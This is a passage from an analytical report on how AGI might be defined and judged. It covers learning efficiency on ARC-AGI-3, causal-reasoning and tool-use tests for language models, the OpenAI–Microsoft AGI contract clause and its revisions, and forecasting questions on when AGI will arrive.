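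The foundation's stated aim is to measure the remaining gap between AI and people, so it plans to release new versions of its test, though a critic could complain that it replaces each one as soon as a machine passes it. Like DeepMind's ten faculties, the series can therefore rule AGI out more easily than confirm it. The foundation has not published a rule for deciding that no important gap remains.

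Chollet's formula gives a second reason for caution. The number of actions roughly measures *E*, a system's experience within the game, but not *B*, the knowledge it brings with it. A model trained on a million similar games might solve a new one in very few moves, and nobody could tell from its score that it had seen such games before. Opus 5 may be an example, since it was developed after the format became public. Its improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. When a Witness game combined familiar rules in an unusual way, Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on the genre, though his results cannot show what Anthropic used.

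People also bring prior knowledge from decades of handling objects and, often, playing video games. Chollet therefore recommended comparing only systems with similar prior knowledge. It is hard to match a person with a model trained on much of the internet, and ARC-AGI-3 does so only partly, by leaving out words and cultural symbols.

Efficiency also depends on which resource one counts. Astra learned more efficiently than the human players when measured by actions, but less efficiently when measured by money. Its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the human players cost about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots cost against score for this reason, but the score does not include cost.

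### Learning after deployment

Pei Wang has long defined intelligence as the ability to adapt to one's environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. He means that a system must cope with problems its designers did not foresee, and respond in time with limited computing power. AIXI does not meet this definition because it has infinite computing power and so never needs to economise.

Wang's definition requires a system to keep adapting for as long as it operates. Even a highly skilled program would not qualify if it stopped learning after it left the laboratory. The definition describes a kind of system rather than a level of ability, so a system with modest abilities could meet it. It sets no passing score and does not compare systems with humans, and two judges who accept it could still disagree about whether a given system is AGI.

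Many researchers now ask for a similar ability called continual learning, which means gaining new knowledge and skills after release without losing old ones. GPT-5's zero for memory storage on the AGI Score reflects its lack of this ability. A model whose network is fixed after release can keep what it later learns only in notes, saved reasoning or files.

The ARC-AGI-3 results of 2026 show that this can work well for the length of one game. GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra both improved greatly when they could keep their earlier reasoning, with no change to their networks. PRO-LONG, a more elaborate harness, let Astra write and run code, and Astra built up software as it played. In a maze with guards, it began with a route-finding program, then added rules for combat, a model of the patrols' movements and a check of its predictions against what happened.

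The same results provide little evidence about learning across games, because a model's notes last for only one game in the standard harness. The human players attempted about nine games in a session and may have picked up habits that helped with later ones, such as testing every key first. A model in this harness cannot improve in that way between its first game and its fifty-fifth. The basic form of Chollet's formula has the same limit because it assumes that a system starts each task afresh, though he says that others could extend it to lifelong learning.

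Researchers could test continual learning by giving a system all the games in sequence, letting it carry any information from one game to the next, and comparing its efficiency on the first ten games with its efficiency on the last ten. They would need to shuffle the order between runs, in case the later games were easier, and repeat an early game at the end to check for forgetting. A rise in efficiency would be evidence of learning, whether the system stored what it learned in its network or in a file. Requiring the network to change would exclude a system that learned just as well by other means.

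### What users need from a learner

People who use AI might reply that how efficiently a system learns doesn't matter to them. A hospital that buys a program to read scans cares how many tumours it finds, not how many scans it needed in training. If a company can afford to train a model for every job its customers have, the customers get the same service as they would from a system that learns quickly. Chollet accepts much of this. He writes that performance on a task is the right measure if the system's only purpose is that task, exactly as specified.

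But the hospital's needs may change if a new scanner produces different images or a disease appears that no training set contains. A system that learns from a few examples can adjust within days, while one that needs massive training must wait for its makers to collect data and retrain it. Chollet's exception therefore covers fewer users than it seems to, because few jobs stay the same for long. It covers hardly any of what people expect from AGI, which by most definitions should handle problems nobody specified in advance.

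The cost of learning also affects which skills a system will ever have. The ARC-AGI-3 paper argues that today's reasoning models do well in fields they already know broadly and where a computer can check their answers, such as programming. Extending them to another field means paying for data and for ways to check answers. Companies will do this for profitable work first, and may never do it for speakers of a rare language or people in a small trade. A system that learns quickly could serve them too.

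Learning efficiency is therefore good evidence of how a system would do on tasks that no benchmark includes, but it is a poor substitute for skill. Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, since the child learns fast but makes mistakes that any adult would avoid. An employer would need the skills that the adult already has. A machine that could learn any job as efficiently as a person might meet ARC Prize's definition of AGI before it had learned anything. It would meet OpenAI's Charter definition only after it had learned to do most economically valuable work.

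## Causal reasoning and tool use as criteria

Some researchers require AGI to have a particular ability, however well it performs overall. Chollet requires efficient learning, others require an understanding of cause and effect, and some would add tool use. They worry that a system may do well on most tasks through a shortcut that fails when conditions change. For example, a falling barometer predicts rain but doesn't cause it. A system that had learned only which events go together could forecast the weather well, but it might also conclude that moving the barometer's needle would bring rain.

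### Pearl's three levels

The best-known account of what such a system lacks comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), he sorted questions into three levels, which *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, illustrates with medical examples:

1. Association (seeing): what does a symptom tell us about the disease?
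2. Intervention (doing): if I take aspirin, will my headache be cured?
3. Counterfactual (imagining): was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?

Pearl writes an intervention as do(*x*), which *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) explains as setting a variable to *x* from outside and overriding its natural causes. P(recovery | aspirin) is the chance of recovery among people who chose to take aspirin, while P(recovery | do(aspirin)) is the chance if everyone were made to take it.

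The two can differ a great deal. Suppose that 200 people have headaches, half of them mild and half severe, and that people with severe headaches are more likely to take aspirin:

| Headache | Took aspirin | People | Recovered within an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Yes | 20 | 18 (90%) |
| Mild | No | 80 | 64 (80%) |
| Severe | Yes | 80 | 32 (40%) |
| Severe | No | 20 | 6 (30%) |

Of the 100 people who took aspirin, 50 recovered. Of the 100 who didn't, 70 recovered. Aspirin looks harmful, although it helped in both groups, because most of the people who took it had the worse headaches. If severity is the only thing that affects both the choice to take aspirin and the chance of recovery, the effect of an intervention is

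P(recovery | do(aspirin)) = 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40% = 65%,

P(recovery | do(no aspirin)) = 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55%.

A system that relied on the observed figures, 50% and 70%, would tell people to avoid a drug that works.

Counterfactual questions require still more information. Suppose that Ana had a severe headache, took aspirin and recovered. Would she have recovered without it? Even a perfect trial could show only how many people like her recover with aspirin and how many recover without it, say 40 in 100 and 30 in 100. If aspirin never does any harm, 30 of the 40 would have recovered anyway, so the probability that Ana would have is 75%. But the trial results would be the same if aspirin cured 40 people who would otherwise have stayed ill and prolonged the headaches of 30 others who would have recovered without it. In that case the probability for Ana would be 0%. Choosing between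 these possibilities requires knowing how aspirin works.

According to *Measuring Causality* (2019), Pearl thinks machines cannot learn from association alone to make decisions as people do. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) applies a similar argument to language models. Their training data records what happened but not what would have happened otherwise, so the models can learn only the factual part of the full set of possible outcomes.

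This argument is weaker for language models than for a program that sees only tables of patient data. Text includes clinical trial reports, repair manuals and people's explanations of their mistakes, so a model can learn from it that aspirin relieves headaches. But recalling many causal facts is different from working out a new case, and a useful test has to separate the two.

### Causal models and world models

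Brenden Lake and three other cognitive scientists arrived at a similar requirement by studying how people learn. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), they argued that a machine with human-like learning would need causal models so that it could explain what it sees as well as recognise patterns. They wrote that people can learn a new concept from one or a few examples because they already have intuitive theories of how objects and other people behave.

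One example Lake and his colleagues used was Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. A neural network of the time needed hundreds of hours of play to become competent. A person can learn the game in minutes and then pursue a different goal, such as getting the lowest possible score, without learning the game again. The researchers attributed this flexibility to the player's model of how the game works, which remains useful when the goal changes.

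Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, rejects the term AGI but holds that any machine with human-level intelligence must be able to predict how its actions will change the world. In Pearl's terms, this is the ability to answer questions about intervention. LeCun's 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposes a system that makes these predictions with a component called a world model and uses them to compare several plans before acting on one. The system would learn largely by watching and would predict the important features of a scene rather than every pixel.

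Both proposals are hard to use as criteria for AGI because they concern a system's inner workings, which outsiders often cannot inspect. Hendrycks and colleagues turn the idea into a test of results, in which a system must spot physically implausible events in a video. They say this task covers Meta's work on world models. It is easier to apply, but it tests only whether a system can recognise an implausible event, not whether it can predict the effects of its own actions. A system with a good model of physics might also fail because of poor visual perception.

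### Tests of causal reasoning in language models

A model may state that smoking causes cancer only because it was trained on text that says so, and researchers have tried several ways to rule out such memorised answers. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models scored much lower on CausalProbe 2024, which used recent news they had not seen in training, than on earlier benchmarks. Corr2Cause tested whether models could work out what a list of correlations implies about causes. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) recounts that 17 models did little better than chance, and that models with extra training on such questions did well at first but no longer did when the variables were renamed.

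A third approach is to have a program write new questions. CLADDER, released in 2023, generates yes-or-no questions at all three of Pearl's levels and calculates the answers. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, generated 9,866 such questions, and GPT-5.5 with reasoning switched on answered 94.7% correctly. But a random forest, a simple statistical classifier, scored 87% after training on similar questions. It used only surface features, such as the length of the question, the presence of certain words and the first two probabilities.

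Many questions about a treatment's average effect give the probability of an outcome with and without the treatment, then ask whether the treatment would make the outcome more likely. Comparing the two probabilities is enough to answer them. This shortcut gives the wrong answer in the aspirin example, so its nearly perfect record suggests that CLADDER rarely includes such reversals. In another type of question, the right answer depends only on whether the question says that one thing does or does not affect another.

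Clarke and colleagues also removed information that a causal reasoner would need. Five leading models lost only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points of accuracy without the background conditions and the description of what causes what. A reader might sometimes guess the missing causes from the story, so this result alone is not decisive. But the models were still 11 to 21 points above chance when essential probabilities were missing, which is harder to explain. On one question, GPT-5.2 went from always right to almost always wrong when the researchers deleted "hard" from "hard-working".

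Their explanation is that the models have seen published CLADDER questions and learned the generator's patterns. In support of this, four small open models each scored above 94% after training on 16,000 published examples. However, surface features do not explain every result. On one type of counterfactual question, the random forest scored 48.6%, no better than guessing, while GPT-5.5 scored 70% without reasoning and 94% with it. The gain from reasoning suggests that the model was working out some of the answers, even if training on similar questions helped.

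The same models did no better than chance on CounterBench, a separate set of counterfactual questions with abstract variable names. They scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, while the random forest scored 79.1%. Clarke and colleagues take this as evidence that success on CLADDER does not carry over to other questions. But it is odd that GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did equally badly. The researchers asked these models for one-word answers, which may be part of the reason. Repeating the test with full written answers would show how much of the failure comes from the prompt.

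The strongest result in the models' favour comes from an experiment in which they had to discover causes for themselves. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, gave players four objects and a machine that only "nexioms" can switch on. Two of the objects were nexioms. Under the OR rule, either one was enough, and under the AND rule the machine needed both. Players chose which objects to test together and when to stop, then had to identify the nexioms and the rule. The numbers who got everything right were:

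| Player | AND rule | OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

"Nexiom" is an invented word, so it is harder for a model to rely on the many published studies of a similar machine that responds to "blickets". A model might still recognise the design, but it could not have memorised the answer, because the two nexioms changed between trials. Random guessing would get everything right about once in 32 attempts. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) reports that the earlier models GPT-3 and PaLM could not work out causes from observations in tasks of this kind,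 and that agents in a 2025 study found OR rules but missed AND rules. GPT-5's result is therefore a large improvement.

Samiei and colleagues more cautiously say that models explore less efficiently and still lag behind the top human players on AND rules. But they define the top players as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them on accuracy. Efficiency is a fairer comparison. With the AND rule, the six top players averaged 8.5 tests, GPT-5 averaged 10.4 when it succeeded, and successful adults as a whole averaged 11.2.

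Models also compare well with people at judging between known causes. If a burglar or a cat could have set off an alarm, finding the cat in the room should make a burglar seem less likely. Psychologists call this explaining away, and people do too little of it. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, gave more than 20 models the same 11 judgments that 48 students had made in an earlier study. Some versions replaced the names of the causes with random strings such as "u8jzPde0Ig" to prevent models from using prior knowledge of the subject. Most models explained away more strongly than the students, and most avoided another common human error, treating two independent causes as if one made the other more likely.

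The study covers only one arrangement of causes and does not say how strong each cause is, so its questions have no correct answers. The models also kept more strictly to the causes in the question, whereas people seemed to allow for unmentioned ones. That may make people look less consistent on the test, but allowing for other causes is useful when the real cause is not among those listed.

All these tests are set in small closed worlds. Open questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on, have no known correct answer. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) collected 220 such questions and scored each answer on its chain of causes and how well it covered the mechanisms that mattered. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 64.6%. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, graded the answers, and half of the score depends on whether the answer clearly states each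 causal link, not whether the link is true. The result is therefore better evidence about the quality of the models' explanations than about their ability to predict the effects of a change.

### Tool use as an ability

Animal researchers have long treated tool use as a sign of intelligence, especially when an animal chooses between tools, combines them or makes a new one. In a well-known 2002 experiment, Alex Weir, Jackie Chappell and Alex Kacelnik watched a captive New Caledonian crow called Betty bend a straight wire into a hook and use it to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube. Betty may have been adapting an existing technique rather than inventing one, because researchers later found that wild crows of the same species bend twigs when they make tools.

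The same doubt arises with machines. GPT-6 Astra made a tool when it wrote a route-finding program to get through a maze in ARC-AGI-3. But its training data probably included many such programs, so this is weak evidence that it could invent an unfamiliar tool.

DeepMind's list of ten faculties places tool use under generation, as a form of action alongside moving a body and controlling a computer. Burnell and colleagues define it as using "external objects, systems, or resources" to help pursue a goal. Generation covers only how well a system carries out an action. Planning which action to take belongs to executive functions, learning a new tool's commands to learning, and reasoning about cause and effect to problem solving. Betty's hook would therefore count towards several faculties, and a high score for generation would not show that a system could have devised it. The AGI Score has no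 separate category for tool use or causal reasoning, but it includes a test of moving a mouse pointer and questions about cause and effect, such as what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete.

Testers could find out why an agent fails with tools by varying how much help it gets. Suppose an agent completes 40 of 100 tasks when it must choose from a dozen programs, and 70 when the tester names the right one. Poor choice of program would then account for 30 of the original 60 failures. The other 30 tasks failed for some other reason, such as using the program clumsily or misunderstanding the task. Testers could then replace the familiar program with a new one and its manual to see whether the agent had learned to use tools in general or only the popular ones.

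Current results mostly don't separate these problems. In the July 2026 round of the Remote Labor Index, even the best agent failed most of the projects with more than 30 professional applications available to it, but an agent that chose the right program could still fail because it misperceived the image or misread the brief. The Center for AI Safety provided more direct evidence when it attributed its automated judge's errors to AI's difficulty in operating professional software.

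### Tools that change what a test measures

Tools cause a different problem when a test is meant to measure another ability, as when a system searches the web during a memory test. Hendrycks and colleagues call strengths that hide a weakness in this way "capability contortions" and warn that they can create a "brittle illusion of general capability".

They give two examples. In the first, developers put whole documents or codebases into a model's context window because the model cannot store new memories. This is expensive, can overload the model's attention and, they argue, will not work for tasks that depend on weeks of accumulated experience. In the second, developers use web search to try to make up for two failures. The model cannot reliably recall what it learned in training, and it has no lasting record of its dealings with a user. Search helps with the first failure but does little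 for the second, since private conversations are not on the web.

Burnell and colleagues would still test the whole system, including its built-in tools. They point out that the human brain also consists of different systems working together, so having separate parts does not make a machine less intelligent. They measure memory by how well a system keeps track of information over time, whatever mechanism it uses, so a file of notes that comes with the product can count as memory.

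Their minimum safeguard, giving the human participants the same tools, makes a comparison fairer, but the test still does not measure what it was meant to measure. Suppose one system answers 80 of 100 history questions from memory and another answers 20. With a search engine, both answer 95, and so do most people, so the scores no longer show which system knows more history. The difference might reappear in a conversation about current politics, where the first system would notice a parallel with the 1930s and the second would never think to search for one.

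The two groups are partly answering different questions. A customer who wants to know what a product can do should test it with all the tools it includes. A researcher who wants to know why it fails, or whether it will work without an internet connection, needs to remove the tools one at a time. A definition of AGI has to specify which test counts, because the verdict may depend on it, as with Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3.

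For most definitions, testing the whole system, including its notes, is the better choice. People keep diaries and look things up, and nobody thinks they lack general intelligence because of it. If long contexts and notes fail on work that lasts for weeks, testers can show this with a task of that length, without banning the notes. Without such long tasks, testers will give too much credit to a system whose workaround lasts only as long as the test.

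### Whether any of these abilities is necessary

A separate requirement is useful only if a system could pass the other tests without meeting it. A system could pass without causal reasoning when a benchmark contains few cases like the aspirin example. If association and intervention give the same answer to 95 of 100 questions, a system that understands only association can score 95%, but the five it gets wrong would include the cases in which its advice does harm. This is a good reason to test causal reasoning separately, with many questions on which the two answers differ.

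Tests that require a system to act already cover some of this ability. Every move in an ARC-AGI-3 game is an intervention, and a system that learned nothing from the results would use too many moves to score well. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index cover less because they supply the necessary information at the start and rarely require the system to find out what causes what. Counterfactual reasoning, which judges and accident investigators depend on, is the hardest to test. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so testers can grade answers with confidence only in artificial worlds whose rules they know.

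Requiring a causal model inside the system is harder to justify, because people may not always use one. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) asked 142 people about everyday events, such as what happens to soup on the table when Ali turns on the stove. Many people missed that the soup gets colder, though they did well when the soup was on the stove. Overall, people chose the right answer 71% of the time, compared with 90% for DeepSeek-R1 and 87% for GPT-5.2. A second group tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the same question again, so inattention does not explain all the errors.

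Many language models also had difficulty with the same questions. Studdiford and Lupyan interfered with the networks and found that the parts responding to specific content, such as soup or stoves, did more to make the models' answers human-like than the parts responding to abstract structure. They conclude that people's everyday causal reasoning also relies heavily on pattern matching. The evidence about people is indirect, since the researchers could not interfere with human brains in the same way. A defender of Lake's view can reply that people have causal models but sometimes fail to use them. The same explanation could apply to a language model that fails on reworded questions, so it cannot justify a stricter standard for machines.

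The case for requiring causal reasoning is strongest when systems are judged by results, such as whether they can predict what an action will do in an unfamiliar situation. A system that could do this reliably would have the practical ability that Pearl, Lake and LeCun want, whether or not anyone could find a causal model inside it.

The case for making tool use a separate requirement is weaker. A machine that could do everything people do with calculators and spreadsheets without using them would be just as general. Most human work involves tools, so realistic work tests already penalise systems that use them badly. But these tests may not detect that a system can't learn new tools, because it can do well on a benchmark built on popular software by training on that software. Adding a few unfamiliar programs to the benchmark would expose this problem and also test the system's ability to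 learn.

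## Who decides: contracts, expert panels and forecasting questions

Even with a complete list of required abilities, someone would have to decide whether a system has them. Who decides mattered commercially for seven years, because AGI was a term in the contract between OpenAI and its largest investor, Microsoft. A declaration that OpenAI had built AGI could have ended Microsoft's rights to the technology.

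### The AGI clause from 2019 to 2024

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing power. The licence would exclude anything that counted as AGI. According to heise online's *General artificial intelligence*, which cites the New York Times, this clause was meant to stop Microsoft from misusing AGI.

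The contract itself became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in a lawsuit. Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes its definition, which is the same as the Charter's except that "highly autonomous systems" becomes "a highly autonomous system". A collection of specialised programs could therefore meet the Charter's definition but probably not the contract's. "Most", "humans" and "outperforms" are equally open to interpretation in both.

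Because the definition was so loose, who applied it mattered more than how it was worded. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's position in 2023 was that its six-member nonprofit board would decide when the company had attained AGI. Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would then not cover that system. The board's duty to the nonprofit's mission, rather than to investors, is a reason to trust it with the decision. But the board also governed the company that would gain from a declaration, and it had published no test that Microsoft could hold it to.

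In December 2024, the news site The Information reported a second condition, found in documents that OpenAI had given to investors. Under an undisclosed 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI "only when" its systems had the ability to generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion (passage reproduced in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*).

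The quoted wording differs in two ways from the simple rule, common in retellings of the report, that AGI means $100 billion in profit. First, "only when" makes the profits a necessary condition, and The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes them as an addition to the requirement to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work, so a very profitable chatbot would not have been enough. Second, the systems needed only the "ability" to generate the money. Unlike profits already earned, which an accountant can check, that ability has to be forecast, and the two companies might have disagreed about the forecast as much as about intelligence.

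The threshold makes sense as a commercial term because OpenAI had capped what its investors could earn, and Microsoft would keep its rights at least until OpenAI could pay those investors in full. It also put AGI a long way off. OpenAI lost about $5 billion in 2024 and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. If it had made $20 billion a year from 2029, its total profit would have reached $100 billion at the end of 2033, however capable its models were by then.

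### The expert panel of October 2025

In June 2025 The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that Microsoft was withholding its approval of OpenAI's planned restructuring because it wanted the clause removed. Under the compromise that OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October, OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft also received a stake of roughly 27% in the restructured company and, as Fortune (2025) noted, access through 2032 to OpenAI's models, including any that reached AGI.

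The last of these terms removed most of the threat in the original clause, since Microsoft could no longer lose the models and products it sold. What still depended on AGI was whether its rights were exclusive, how long it could see OpenAI's confidential research methods, and how long OpenAI had to share its revenue:

| Term | Agreement of October 2025 | Amendment of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
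| Exclusive rights for Microsoft | Until AGI | Ended |
| Microsoft's access to research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not in the announcement |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

The payments gave each side a financial interest in the verdict. OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to a source in The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026). On annual revenue of $50 billion, that would be $10 billion, and the payments could have stopped once the panel agreed that OpenAI had built AGI. An outside panel was a sensible check on that incentive, but it could act only after OpenAI declared AGI, so OpenAI controlled the timing. The published terms gave no one else a way to request a ruling if OpenAI kept quiet about a system that met the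 definition.

The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* objected that the companies had not said who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use. The objection is a strong one, because experts without agreed criteria would each have to apply their own definition, and the result would depend on who they were. Suppose that 40% of qualified researchers would call a certain system AGI, and that the companies draw three of them at random. The chance that at least two of the three say yes is

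3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ ≈ 35%.

So about one time in three, the panel would verify AGI even though most of the field disagreed. With eleven members, the chance falls to about 25%, which is still high for a decision worth billions. Published criteria would help more than extra members, because the experts would then be answering the same question.

On 27 February 2026, the day OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, it published a joint statement with Microsoft saying that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). The statement did not repeat the definition, so outsiders could not tell whether the profit condition was still in force or whether the panel would have had to consider it.

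### What the April 2026 amendment changed

Two months later the companies amended the agreement. According to The Information, as cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, OpenAI's plan to sell products through Amazon's cloud service prompted the change because Microsoft feared the plan might breach its contract.

The announcement by OpenAI (2026) does not mention AGI. It comes closest when it says that OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same share of its revenue, now with a capped total, until the end of 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". That phrase applies only to the payments. Microsoft's licence no longer depends on AGI either, but for other reasons. It already ran through 2032 with or without AGI, and it is now non-exclusive, so a declaration of AGI can no longer end its exclusivity.

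Willison takes the phrase about technology progress to mean that the clause has ended, "as far as I can tell". The Irish Times had firmer evidence. It reported that the companies had scrapped the clause, and quoted a person familiar with Microsoft's position who was glad to be rid of "the fear of them triggering the AGI clause". The announcement doesn't mention research methods, but OpenAI told the paper that it was winding down the transfer of its most advanced research, except for what Microsoft needs to sell the products.

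Microsoft gave up exclusivity but gained certainty, because the contract now uses the dates 2030 and 2032 instead of AGI, a concept Microsoft and OpenAI had argued about for years. Applying these dates doesn't require an expert panel.

### AGI in court and in law

In February 2024 Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company, accusing it of abandoning its founding mission. He asked the court for "a judicial determination that GPT-4 constitutes Artificial General Intelligence", according to Freethink's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and claims it has achieved AGI*. His complaint, which The Decoder quotes, claimed "on information and belief" (that is, as a belief without first-hand knowledge) that GPT-4 was "an AGI algorithm" and therefore outside Microsoft's licence.

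A contract can reverse the positions that rivals usually take. Musk, a rival of OpenAI, argued that GPT-4 was more advanced than the company claimed. In its answer to his later federal suit, OpenAI (2025) described GPT-4 only as a breakthrough "on the path to AGI".

When the case reached trial in Oakland in April 2026, Musk was still seeking a ruling on AGI. Observer's *The Real Stakes Behind Elon Musk’s Showdown with Sam Altman* (2026) says he asked the court to determine whether OpenAI's models, including GPT-4, were "approaching" AGI. This claim is weaker than the one in his first complaint and would have helped him less, since a model that only approaches AGI is still pre-AGI technology and falls within the licence.

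Musk's testimony also weakened the original claim. On the stand, he described AGI as when AI becomes "as smart as any human" and said "we are getting close to that point", according to AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). If AI was only getting close in 2026, then GPT-4, released three years earlier, was not AGI by that definition.

The court never had to choose a definition of AGI. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the nine jurors deliberated for two hours and found that Musk had filed his suit too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted their finding and dismissed his claims.

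The EU's AI Act of 2024, the broadest law on AI so far, does not use the term "artificial general intelligence". It regulates "general-purpose AI models" and places extra duties on developers of the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers can calculate this number before training begins, but it measures the computation used in training rather than the model's capabilities. The law therefore lets developers argue that a model above the threshold is not among the most capable, and lets regulators add models below it to the group.

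### Two forecasting questions with a list of tests

Forecasters have the same need for a ruling as the parties to a contract. Nobody can score a prediction about AGI unless the question specifies what would count as its arrival. Metaculus, a website where volunteers submit probabilities and the site combines them, has two long-running questions of this kind. Each requires a single system to pass four tests:

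| | "Weakly general AI" | "First general AI system" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the type that would have won the Loebner Silver Prize, from a former chatbot contest | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to expose the machine |
| Language or knowledge | At least 90% on a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | An average of at least 90%, and at least 75% in every subject, on a multiple-choice test by Hendrycks and others |
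| Mathematics or programming | The 75th percentile of students on the maths section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam | At least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt |
| Action | Exploring all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Assembling a detailed model of a Ferrari from instructions written for people |
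| Forecast in July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 |

Both questions also require the system to be "unified", which excludes a package of four separate programs. The system must be able, for instance, to explain its reasoning on an exam question or report on its progress in the game.

The second question can resolve through a direct demonstration, a confident and credible statement by the developers that their system can pass the four tests, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts. A company cannot resolve it just by announcing AGI, because its statement has to be about the tests.

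The two lists describe quite different machines. A typical graduate could do everything on the first, except perhaps Montezuma's Revenge, which takes patience. The second requires a robot, which most company definitions do not, and this may be its hardest condition. A system could score 100% on the AGI Score without being able to handle physical objects.

Some of the precise conditions are now outdated. The Loebner contest last took place in 2019. The first question also allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the system's training data, which was a reasonable precaution when developers trained small models on chosen material. Training data drawn from much of the internet probably includes more than ten, and developers may not know how many. They could therefore be unable to show that a system met this condition, even if it was clearly good enough at school mathematics.

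The knowledge test in the second question has a different fault. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema and colleagues found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked, including wrong answers in the official key. A system that knew virology perfectly might therefore score below 75% in that subject and fail, while one that had memorised the faulty key would pass.

For these reasons, the Metaculus dates are partly forecasts of when someone will run the tests. A system able to explore all 24 rooms would not help to resolve the first question until someone ran the game and published the result, and AI companies have little reason to test their systems on an Atari game from 1984. The roughly 1,800 people behind the 2028 forecast have to account for that delay as well as progress in AI.

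### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute leaves the decision to experts. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), it asked whether most members of its expert panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Under its definition, AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a system that is only average in one of them would not qualify.

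The arrangement resembles the one that OpenAI and Microsoft made in October 2025, but its definition is public and its panel does not have to wait for a company's declaration. Panel members would still have to use judgment. Nobody is likely to test a system against leading professionals in hundreds of occupations, so they would have to extrapolate from tests in fewer occupations.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree by 2100. If it does, the median year was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting competitions. These years are easy to misread because they leave out the futures in which AGI never arrives or arrives after 2100. For a single forecaster with the experts' median answers, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 would be

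0.8 × 0.5 = 40%,

and the chance would reach 50% only at some later date. Anyone who quotes 2050 as the year by which experts think AGI is more likely than not has dropped the condition.

### How wording changes the date

The forecast for Metaculus's "first general AI system" is 2032, and the institute's expert median is 2050. This 18-year gap combines the effect of the institute's stricter definition with a difference in opinion between two groups of people. People who forecast AI in their free time may expect faster progress than the institute's experts do. The two dates are not enough to separate these effects. The two Metaculus forecasts are easier to compare with each other because many of the same people probably answered both, though the groups are not identical.

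A survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, comes much closer to measuring the effect of the definition alone. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues report answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The survey, from late 2023, divided them at random between two definitions:

- high-level machine intelligence, when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers;
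- full automation of labour, when unaided machines can do the same for every occupation.

Both groups were asked to consider what was feasible, even if nobody had adopted it, and to ignore cases in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. The dates for a 10% chance were closer together, at 2027 and 2037.

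The researchers were randomly assigned one of the two definitions, so both groups should have had similar opinions about AI, and a 69-year gap is far too large to be due to chance. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Full automation should therefore be possible no later than high-level machine intelligence, but the researchers predicted that it would come later.

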